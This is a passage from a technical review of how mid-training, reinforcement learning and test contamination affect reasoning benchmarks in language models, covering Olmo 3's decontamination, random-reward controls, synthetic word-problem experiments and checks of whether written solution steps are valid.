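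According to another explanation, described in *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Supporters of this explanation calculate that clipping has too small an effect to matter, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers have found contamination in Qwen2.5-Math only in evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and argues that the problems in its own RL training were clean. This doesn't refute the contamination account, because leaked evaluation problems are enough to inflate scores on those problems.

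*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of an OLMo 2 model on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the results differed. Chance differences in which answers earned a reward can't explain this, so the cause must be what each version had learned before. Random rewards produced little improvement when the prompts were random tokens with no sign of a task. Improvement from random rewards may therefore depend on something that a recognisable task brings out, perhaps a memory, a strategy or a format.

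The question remains open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. In mid-training research, a higher MATH-500 score after RL is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless random rewards fail to produce a similar gain in the same model.

### Olmo 3 and its public training data

Ettinger and colleagues ran this control on Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including about 19 billion of machine-written mathematics and about 8 billion of reasoning traces on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. Most traces came from existing collections. The developers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write new ones for tasks such as making a mistake and recovering from it, or working backwards from an answer. They also generated puzzles whose answers a program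 could check, and kept only the traces with correct answers.

To remove test problems, the developers wrote a program that samples short runs of tokens from each training document and looks them up in an index of test questions. When it finds a match, it searches the surrounding text for more. It then scores the overlap as

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \text{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \text{idf}(y)}$$

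Here U_t is the set of token runs in the training passage, U_e is the set in the test question, and idf gives more weight to rare runs. The program combines this score with the overlap in the answer and any accompanying passage, and discards the document if the total is high enough. Because the program compares wording rather than meaning, a lightly edited copy of the lamp problem would probably score high, but a retelling about a baker and 40 loaves would not.

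The search found entire test sets in the data, often in widely used public collections. To measure the effect, the developers mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens with and without the leaked material. Removing it substantially lowered scores on competition mathematics and on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. The program also removed the benchmarks' official training examples, including over 60,000 from DROP. A model can legitimately learn from these examples, so some of the drop may not be due to memorised answers.

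All of GSM8K had leaked into the training data, yet the model scored higher on it after the developers removed the copies. The developers repeat a suggestion that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. GSM8K scores are sensitive to format. In a smaller trial, adding special chat markers to the mid-training data cut the score from 49 to 0, because the model printed the markers in its answers and the scoring program couldn't read the answers. Finding that a test leaked therefore doesn't show that the leak raised the score.

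The developers then applied RL to the base model. With correct rewards, its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly and then more slowly. With random rewards, no benchmark score improved, and some fell. The developers see this as evidence that they had removed the test problems. The result fits that explanation, but Llama and OLMo 2 also gained little or nothing from random rewards, and nobody has shown that their training data were free of test problems. Olmo 3 may simply lack whatever strategy or format random rewards bring out in Qwen. Applying random rewards to the version mid-trained on the leaked data would have been a more direct test.

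Olmo 3 had trained on billions of tokens of reasoning traces before RL, and random rewards didn't raise its scores. Its gains from correct rewards therefore can't be explained by RL making existing habits more frequent regardless of the reward. The amount of reasoning data also affected what the model could learn from RL. Of two early versions compared, the one trained on too little reasoning data never learned to write longer answers and didn't backtrack or check its work.

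The developers also tested the combined effect of the traces and instruction data. With the total held at 100 billion tokens, including both raised the average mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. But the developers ran this experiment before removing the test problems, and the instruction data included Flan, one of the most contaminated collections, so leaked problems may account for some of the 5.6-point gain.

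### Changing the names, numbers and wording

Even after exact copies are removed, a model can learn a narrow method for one kind of problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. The models they tested, now far out of date, did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail, such as five of the lamps being slightly smaller than the rest.

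Ettinger and colleagues tested more recent base models on both benchmarks. Four of them scored between 80.6% and 81.3% on GSM8K but differed more on GSM-Symbolic, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.2%, Olmo 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B scored 61.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.6%. The drop of 17 to 25 points doesn't by itself show that the models had memorised GSM8K, because the GSM-Symbolic score combines three sets of problems, two of which are probably the benchmark's harder versions, which add conditions to each problem.

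The paper doesn't give separate GSM-Symbolic scores before and after mid-training, but its averages allow an estimate. During mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's average over GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and MATH rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its MATH score rose from 12.2 to 41.4. The average of the other two must have risen from about 29 to 69. Even if the model had scored 100 on GSM8K after mid-training, it would have needed 38 on GSM-Symbolic to reach that average. Before mid-training, its GSM-Symbolic score can't have been above 29 unless it did better on these altered problems than on the GSM8K originals, which no model in the comparison did. So its GSM-Symbolic score rose by at least 9 points, and probably by much more.

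This looks like good evidence against simple memorisation of GSM8K. But the mid-training data included 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics made for the previous model, OLMo 2, partly by generating new problems from GSM8K's training examples. For MATH, the developers generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training examples. The model was therefore trained on altered versions of benchmark problems, so test problems with new names and numbers resemble its training data. The improvement shows that it learned methods that work with different numbers, but not that those methods extend to problems with a different structure.

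Even smaller changes can help to detect memorisation. If a model has memorised a text, altering a few characters may make its performance drop sharply, whereas a model that relies on general patterns should get worse gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for programming this way in *Learned or Memorized?*. They altered each input in increasingly strong steps, though never so much that a person would answer differently, and measured the largest drop in performance from one step to the next.

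StarCoder scored as high as 0.8 on this measure for APPS, a set of programming problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 for most benchmarks. StarCoder's training data is known to include APPS, so the measure detected a real case of exposure. But the models were not very sensitive on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of software faults that many researchers suspect have leaked. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising from these collections rather than memorising them.

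As the researchers acknowledge, a model may also be sensitive because it doesn't understand the problem well. Low sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a model that fails on the original input has little performance left to lose. The models they describe date from 2024 or earlier, and the study doesn't compare them before and after mid-training.

### Problems newer than the model

Testing on problems published after a model's training avoids exact leaks, but these tests are often small. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. With one attempt per problem, always choosing the most probable token, it scored higher on AIME 2025 (16.7%) than on AIME 2024 (13.3%). Extra attempts reduce the randomness in the answers but don't make up for having only 30 problems. If a model always solved a third of the problems that such a competition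 might set and never solved the rest, its score would typically vary by about 9 points from year to year.

PRISM provides the most relevant check for mid-training on worked solutions. Runwal and colleagues removed duplicates from their reasoning datasets but otherwise used most of them as published, so the data could easily have included old AIME problems. They therefore also tested two mid-trained models on the 2026 AIME, which took place after the models were trained. Both did about as well on it as on the 2024 problems. This suggests that remembering old problems accounts for little of the improvement on AIME after mid-training, at least in these two models.

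The problems in a new AIME have the same length, style, topics and form of answer as those of earlier years. A high score is evidence that a model can accurately solve new problems of a familiar kind, but not that it can do the same with longer or differently structured ones.

New tests also don't stay new for long. Olmo 3's developers collected web pages until June 2025, four months after the 2025 AIME, so those pages could include the competition's problems. The model's score on the 2025 test depends on how well the search program removed them.

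### Machine-checked proofs

A model that proves an open conjecture cannot have memorised the proof, because no training data can contain it. If the proof is in a language such as Lean, a computer can also check that every step is valid, even when the proof is long. But when mathematicians guide the search, the proof shows what the model can do with their help and a proof checker, not what it can do alone.

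A perfect checker stops errors from compounding. In the formula by Yu and colleagues, e₊ is the share of wrong steps that a model accepts by mistake. With a perfect checker, e₊ is zero, so every accepted step is right, even if most of the model's attempts are wrong. The model must still find a right step, which can be very hard. A finished proof doesn't show how often the model's steps were right before checking, or how reliable its reasoning is without a checker.

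Such a proof also does not show what mid-training contributed, because a model's abilities come from all of its training. To isolate the effect of mid-training, a developer would have to build a version of the model without it and give that version the same later training, help and problem.

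## Controlled experiments with small models and synthetic problems

Because outsiders rarely know exactly what a large model was trained on, some researchers train small models from scratch on problems that a program generates. They decide how many steps each problem takes and which combinations of steps appear at each stage of training. The program also computes every intermediate result, so it can check a model's steps as well as its answer. However, a small model trained on artificial problems may not learn the way a large model trained on much of the internet does.

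### Word problems with a known number of steps

The most direct test of mid-training comes from Carnegie Mellon University. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters. The smallest model in PRISM is 30 times as large.

Their program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity, linked to the other quantities it depends on. It then adds numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival, with a worked solution. They measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. The lamp problem, for example, would count as four.

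Pre-training used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards, the model could solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Mid-training used the same next-token loss, but mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Easier problems made up a fifth of the mix to limit forgetting. RL used the same mix, and the tests included problems with up to 20 operations.

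An answer counted as correct only if the steps were right too. The model had to compute every quantity in the reference solution from the right earlier quantities and get the right value. The lamp solution with two wrong signs would fail. The check also rejects a valid solution that bypasses one of the reference quantities. It ignores extra quantities, so a solution can contain an irrelevant false step and still pass.

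This design removes several of the doubts about PRISM. The base model had already learned to write solutions in the required form, so mid-training couldn't raise its score just by teaching the format. A program wrote the solutions, so the model wasn't imitating a stronger model. The researchers also removed exact duplicates from the training and test problems. A test problem could still differ from a training problem only in its numbers, unless it had more operations than any training problem.

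### Five ways to spend the same computation

Zhang and colleagues then compared mid-training and RL under a fixed budget. To put both on one scale, they converted RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

Here N is the number of problems, r = 6 is the number of attempts at each, and L = 2,048 is the length of a problem and its solution in tokens. The factor 5/3 comes from counting arithmetic operations. For a model with P parameters, training on one token takes about 6P operations. In RL, each token takes 2P operations to generate, 2P to run through a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, and 6P for the update. The total is 10P, or 5/3 of the operations per token in mid-training.

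The table shows the five splits for the smallest budget they list.

| Split | Mid-training tokens | Problems used in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training alone | 1.05 billion | 0 |
| Light RL (20%) | 0.84 billion | 10,240 |
| Medium RL (50%) | 0.52 billion | 25,600 |
| Heavy RL (80%) | 0.21 billion | 40,960 |
| RL alone | 0 | 51,200 |

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training alone and mid-training with light RL did better than heavy RL or RL alone, and mid-training with light RL had the best pass@1. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, heavy RL did best, and mid-training and RL together beat RL alone by 10.8%.

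The researchers call the problems with 11 to 14 operations "OOD-edge", where OOD stands for "out of distribution". That label is accurate for the base model but not after mid-training, which consisted mostly of such problems. The paper formally defines a problem as out of distribution only if it has more operations than any problem in any stage of training, so only the problems with 15 to 20 operations qualify. The success of mid-training at 11 to 14 operations confirms the undisputed point that a model gets better at the kind of problem it practises.

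The result at 15 to 20 is more informative, because no training stage included problems that long and every step had to be right. A modest amount of mid-training made RL more effective on these problems. This is better evidence for a transferable skill than a higher benchmark score, although the longer problems use the same kinds of operation and the same three settings as the shorter ones.

The accounting of computation is less exact than the formula implies. The main text pairs 1 billion mid-training tokens with 100 steps of RL, but the formula converts 100 steps to 2.1 billion tokens. If this isn't a misprint, RL alone had about twice the computation and still did worse. But the formula also assumes that every RL sample has the maximum length. If some samples were shorter, RL received less computation than its nominal share.

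Larger budgets also changed the result. With 4.2 billion tokens, heavy RL still had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. From 8.4 billion upwards, RL alone had the best pass@128, although heavy RL kept the best pass@1. With enough computation, then, RL could reach the hardest problems without mid-training, but mid-training still raised the chance of success on each attempt.

### Unfamiliar settings and verified steps

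In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could apply a skill learned in one setting to another. Pre-training included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations but only the simplest school problems, with two operations each. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at all levels. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, the model did not transfer its skill to the school setting after RL. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations.

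One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, so the model had seen a great many school problems by human standards. The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. When the school problems in pre-training covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if RL then used only zoo problems. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether pre-training included the parts the model needs, in a form it can connect to what it has learned. The experiment varied pre-training, so it doesn't show whether mid-training could supply the missing 1% later.

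The researchers also changed the reward in RL. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, and they mixed it with a score for the steps:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{pv}}$$

R_out is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_pv is the share of correct steps. With α = 0.2, a solution with a wrong answer but 9 of 12 correct steps earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Rewarding correct steps raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 points. A stricter version, which rewarded a correct answer only if every step was also correct, helped too.

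Part of this gain is expected, because the test counts an answer as correct only when its steps match the reference, and the new reward trains the model to match those steps. But the gain carried over to problems with more operations than the 11 to 14 used in RL. The method is harder to apply outside synthetic problems, because other problems seldom come with a complete list of correct intermediate results.

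### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Mid-training matters more if RL can only strengthen what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL methods have this limit. They compared ordinary language models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

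Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read some of the solutions. Of 25 school word problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one correct answer with a correct derivation. The same was true for 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems it solved, excluding one unclear case. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

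Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions widened that range. If they are right, the worked solutions in mid-training can add abilities that RL alone would not. One weakness is that many of the test problems were older than the models. Qwen2.5 models can reproduce much of MATH-500 from memory, so the base models may have recalled the answers in some of their rare successes.

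Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this finding with studies in which RL does add ability. In their experiments without mid-training, RL raised pass@1 on problems with 2 to 10 operations but never pass@128. However, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones, by up to 42 points. The model had little to learn from RL on easier problems, and it solved problems with 17 to 20 operations too rarely to learn from them. They conclude that RL adds ability when the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do and earlier training has left room for improvement.

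Later RL helped most when pre-training included some of the harder problems but did not cover them fully. When a fifth of the pre-training problems came from the harder end of the range, RL raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when pre-training covered the harder problems more fully.

This explains part of the disagreement. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@128 was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. But a ceiling doesn't explain why pass@k fell below the base model's in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Those trained models probably did lose some variety, like the model in the earlier example that always solves the same five problems out of ten.

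Whether RL seems to add ability or sharpen it also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1.3%, so it seems unable to solve the problem. If RL raises its chance of success per attempt to 10%, pass@128 becomes almost 100%. One could say that RL taught the model something new or that it made a very rare success common. Both descriptions hold in the theory of reusable parts, because RL recombines parts that imitation has supplied.

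### Combinations left out of mid-training

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* uses puzzles about people on different floors to show how this recombination can depend on mid-training. The model had 124 million parameters and had trained on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text. Mid-training added about 796,000 worked solutions, written by a program that narrows down each person's possible floors until only one arrangement is left. These solutions left out combinations such as the best friend of the person on the highest floor.

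After two passes through these solutions, the model solved 87.0% of new eight- and nine-person puzzles that used only familiar kinds of reference. It solved 1.9% of puzzles of the same size that also used the missing combinations, which appeared two to four times per puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it placed every person on the right floor. If these puzzles each used the missing combinations three times and were otherwise no harder, the model would have handled each use correctly about 28% of the time.

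Mid-training had therefore taught the model to solve one family of puzzles very well, but not to combine the same operations freely. RL could still build on what the model had learned. The next table shows results, in percent, before and after RL that included the missing combinations.

| People in the puzzle | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
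| 8–9 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 12.8 | 73.5 |
| 10–11 | 0.03 | 16.9 | 0.4 | 64.8 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 35.9 |

The results for 10 or more people come from a longer RL run that included puzzles with up to 11 people. No stage of training included puzzles with 12 people, so what the model learned extended to slightly larger puzzles, though with much lower accuracy. Guessing can't explain the scores, because even eight people can occupy eight floors in 40,320 ways. However, the test checked only the final arrangement, so some solutions may have contained false steps.

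Without mid-training, the same model got none of 65,536 attempts right, even on a test with only familiar references. RL applied directly to it would have had almost no correct answers to reward. In this task, mid-training was probably necessary for learning the new combinations, but far from sufficient.

A model's score right after mid-training was also a poor guide to which version would do best after RL. The version with the best single-attempt score on the missing combinations before RL, 2.1%, reached only 12.2% afterward, while the version that began at 1.9% reached 24.5%. Extending the second version's mid-training from two passes to four raised its score on familiar references to 90.7% but lowered its final score on the missing combinations to 15.2%. Longer mid-training isn't always harmful, though. With a lower learning rate, four passes led to a better final score than two.

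*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* mainly proposes to stop treating these stages as separate. The researchers added worked solutions to the last part of pre-training and kept some during RL. Before RL, the resulting models did worse on the missing combinations than the best model trained in stages, but after RL the best of them did better, including on puzzles with 12 people. They also kept more of their general abilities. Worked solutions may thus be more useful when supplied continually than in a single block.

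### Two letters' worth of reasoning

In a well-known sceptical paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string.

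On the combinations in the training data, the models got every step and answer right. The researchers then trained on three of the four pairs of operations and tested the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the right intermediate string almost every time, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right.

Another test produced the opposite error. Changing the letters of a string and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating first, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Models trained on one order and asked for the other got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong, because they followed the order they had learned.

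Accuracy also fell sharply when the strings were longer or shorter than in training, or when the number of operations changed. Zhao and colleagues describe such reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They found similar results for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same task.

The models did fail on the fourth pair, but the training data made this likely. Whenever rotation came first in the three training pairs, the change of letters followed. A model could ignore the second instruction in that case and still get every training example right. Nothing in training connected one rotation to another, so the theory by Kong and colleagues offers no guarantee here. The models also recovered quickly after training on a tiny amount of the missing data, which suggests that they lacked one connection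 rather than the operations themselves.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If no single loss can exceed B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on test problems satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound guarantees good performance on familiar problems, but it doesn't prove poor performance on unfamiliar ones. If none of the test problems could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the right side is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. The theorem then allows a model to solve all of the new problems or none of them.

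### Training on short chains

Liang, Yuan and Zhou got much better results on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model that had already been through ordinary training, to apply chains of five operations to strings of six symbols. The operations included reversing the string and removing repeated symbols. The table shows percentage accuracy on chains of different lengths.

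| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step examples, with traces | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step examples, with traces | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step examples, with traces | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three-step examples, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Training on three-step chains was enough for the model to solve most nine-step chains, provided it wrote out its steps. The model could also combine operations in new ways. When the researchers limited one operation to one-step training examples, the model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step chains, depending on the operation. The researchers report that experiments on GSM8K support the same conclusion.

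The model's method was still not fully reliable. After training on three-step chains, it scored 99.3% on three steps but 79.3% on nine. A constant error rate per step would have given about 98% on nine, so each step became less reliable as the chain grew. This could be because one of the operations duplicates symbols, which makes the strings longer in later steps, or because the longer traces were unfamiliar.

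To explain the success, Liang and colleagues prove that the loss on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on its steps, where the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. A model that is good at each step can therefore solve a chain it has never seen. The theorem assumes that the training data cover the individual steps and that the text at each point contains everything needed for the next step.

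The researchers designed their traces to meet the second condition by repeating the current string and the remaining operations at every step. A nine-step chain then becomes nine versions of nearly the same small task. When they removed this information, average accuracy on seven-step chains with new combinations fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. This resembles the earlier result in which restating the current equation helped a model solve it.

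The trace format and the variety of operations may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Zhao and colleagues. Ordinary pre-training may also have helped, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the pre-trained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned had trouble similar to that of the small ones. Neither experiment changes these factors one at a time. Together, the experiments suggest that worked solutions can teach a method that extends to longer problems if the examples vary enough and each step is explicit. A model trained on solutions that always combine steps in the same way can come to depend on those combinations.

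### A good strategy abandoned

Even a model that has learned a sound method may not use it when a problem looks different. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to take a function's code and an output and find several inputs that would produce that output.

Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. A model can reason that the first input digit must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and so on. The researchers call this derivation. It can also guess whole four-digit strings and test them one by one, which they call enumeration. There are 10,000 such strings, and the number grows tenfold with each extra digit.

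After RL, the model was right about 90% of the time on functions it hadn't seen, with outputs of the usual length. Another language model classified the traces and judged that 85% used derivation. The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs. On the three harder changes, which involved longer outputs or functions that change the length of a string, the model used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that change the length. In most failures, the model listed guesses until it ran out of tokens.

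The model had learned a valid strategy in training and generally used it, but it fell back on a worse one when the problems became less familiar. Tests within the usual range wouldn't have revealed this, even if they had checked every step.

Adding problems with exactly one solution helped. These were less like the test problems, which asked for several solutions, and they weren't clearly harder. But they made each backward step more certain and so gave the model more practice at derivation. When half of the training problems had exactly one solution, the model used derivation almost twice as often on unfamiliar problems and was substantially more accurate on them. Its accuracy on the usual problems hardly changed. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on familiar problems but differ greatly on new ones because their training encouraged different strategies.

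This experiment concerns RL, not mid-training, but it suggests asking whether the solutions in mid-training data make a model more likely to learn a general method than a shortcut. Adding harder problems may not be enough to have that effect.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show what can cause success or failure better than they predict how often either happens in a large model. Zhang and colleagues can attribute an improvement to mid-training because they changed little else. Their figures, such as the 1% threshold, depend on a model with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, three kinds of story and one style of solution. A large model has been trained on far more settings and has more ways to connect them. It can also backtrack and check its work, but the program-written solutions in these studies include no examples of either.

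Some of the conclusions are more credible because results from larger models support them. In PRISM, RL also worked better after mid-training, but the mid-trained models had more computation and solutions from stronger models. The Carnegie Mellon study removed both advantages and still found a benefit at the budgets where it combined the two stages. OctoThinker and the floor puzzles also both show that scores before RL can be misleading.

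Failures in small models are harder to generalize to larger ones. A model with 100 million parameters may fail because it is too small to represent a method or because its training data didn't require it to learn one, and adding parameters helps only with the first problem. The failures on letter transformation persisted across a wide range of model sizes, which suggests that the data was the cause. But Qwen3-4B succeeded on a similar task, so such failures aren't a general property of models trained to predict the next token.

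*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* also tested its method on more realistic data. It trained a model with 760 million parameters on web text, mathematics, code and reasoning traces, and then applied RL to mathematics problems. Mixing mid-training data into RL helped the model keep other knowledge, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same or fell very slightly as the share of mid-training data rose from 0 to 5%. On the floor puzzles, mixing worked solutions into training had improved final accuracy. That benefit may depend on how closely the mixed data matches the RL task, because the two experiments differed in this as well as in size, with a close match only in the puzzles.

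## Checks of whether the written steps are valid, and training on broken steps

The Carnegie Mellon study used zoo and school problems whose steps a program could check. They resemble the problems from iGSM, an older generator of arithmetic word problems. Researchers have used iGSM both to argue that small models learn to reason and to question that argument.

### The evidence for learned reasoning

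In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM problems. Each problem lists quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and the model has to find one of them. They trained one group of models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with up to 23. A solution counted as correct only if its steps also passed an automatic check.

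The models solved about 99% of new problems of familiar length and stayed fairly accurate on longer ones. They can't have memorised the solutions, because the test problems used solution patterns that the researchers had kept out of training. Problems with 15 operations also have at least 7 billion possible patterns, even ignoring names and numbers.

The models also wrote the shortest possible solutions, almost never computing a quantity the question didn't need. To do this, a model has to work out which quantities matter before it writes the first line. To look for such planning, Ye and colleagues froze a trained model and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity to predict whether a given quantity was needed. Before the model had written anything, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. When a model did compute an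 unnecessary quantity, the classifier had usually marked that quantity as needed, so these mistakes seem to begin before the model starts writing.

However, a classifier can find information that a model doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number game that includes backtracking. Given the model's activity near the end of one successful and one failed attempt, a classifier picked out the successful one about 94% of the time. But when the researchers pushed the model's activity in the directions associated with success, its reasoning didn't consistently improve.

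### The Salt Marsh problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues returned to iGSM in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) to ask how often a right answer comes with valid steps. In one of their problems, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses, which is irrelevant to the question. How many organs does the salt marsh have?

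All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so after each operation the solver keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let w be the ilea per manatee, A the manatees per marsh, Q the glands per manatee, m the organs per manatee and z the organs in the marsh. The solution is

$$w = 18,\qquad A = 3 + w = 21,\qquad Q = A = 21$$

$$m = Q + w = 39 \equiv 16,\qquad z = A \times m = 336 \equiv 14 \pmod{23}$$

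A trace has to pass four checks:

- It must define every name before using it. A last step that multiplied m by an undefined B would fail.
- Each step must use exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes. Writing m = A + w would fail, although A and Q are both 21.
- The arithmetic must be right, so 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
- The trace must end with the quantity the question asks for, so it can't stop at m.

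The second check is strict, because Q equals A in the problem and a person might accept A + w as a shortcut. But the checks are also lenient, because they don't test which operation a step uses. If the last step added A and m, the total would be 37, which is also 14 modulo 23. Although that step would add manatees to organs, the trace would pass all four checks and reach the right answer.

### Right answers with invalid traces

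Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid, shortest-possible traces for problems with up to 15 operations, using Ye and colleagues' recipe. The table shows the model's results on 4,096 problems of each length. The last column is calculated from Puduppully and colleagues' counts.

| Operations | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | Wrong answer, invalid trace | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with a right answer |
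|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 29 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 554 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 1,611 | 31.6% | 32% |

A right answer is therefore good evidence of valid steps on familiar problems and much weaker evidence on longer ones. The last column suggests that the evidence weakens because the model makes more mistakes, not because it gets better at reaching right answers through invalid steps. At both 20 and 23 operations, about a third of the invalid traces still led to the right answer.

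Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 366 had faults that a reader could find without seeing the problem, and most of these were traces the program couldn't parse. The other 384, just over half, failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Their arithmetic was right and they looked sound, but nearly all used a wrong quantity somewhere. In 234 cases the value came out the same anyway, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

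These errors would probably cancel less often in ordinary arithmetic. iGSM has only 23 possible values, so two quantities are often equal, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. Some of the 234 may also be harmless shortcuts like A + w. The 31.6% figure is therefore specific to iGSM and its checker, and other tests could give very different rates.

The new study's model was also weaker than the original ones. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of solutions to 23-operation problems had both a right answer and valid steps, but the new study found only 39.7%. Doubling the training raised that figure only to 41.3%. If a third of the original model's other solutions also reached the right answer, only about 9% of its right answers would have had invalid steps.

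Neither model had fully learned a method that works at any length. At 15 operations, 98.3% of the new model's solutions were right in both answer and steps. If the risk of error per operation had stayed the same, about 97% would have been right at 23 operations, but the model did worse than that. The original model also fell further than a constant risk would explain, from 99.1% to 76.8%. Still, a model that solves three quarters of problems eight operations longer than any in its training, with valid steps, has learned much more than a set of memorized solutions.

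Larger models can also give right answers after wrong steps. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on predicting program outputs and compared its intermediate values with those from running the programs. The model predicted 85.6% of outputs correctly but only 63.5% of intermediate values. If each program has about the same number of intermediate values, at least a quarter of those behind right outputs must have been wrong, even if every value behind a wrong output was wrong. A model trained with RL that rewarded correct intermediate values got 91.6% of outputs and 80.7% of intermediate values right.

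### Whether short solutions show planning

The shortest solutions are weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because the training traces were also as short as possible. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of that model's traces contained no unnecessary quantity, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on short traces. Solution length therefore depends heavily on the training examples.

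The test problems also contained little for the models to ignore. Half of the problems with 20 operations mentioned no irrelevant quantity. Every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model could keep calculating until it reached the end. Puduppully and colleagues checked whether this mattered by asking about a different quantity in the same problem. Among correctly answered problems built with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Among those with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity that the original question would have asked for.

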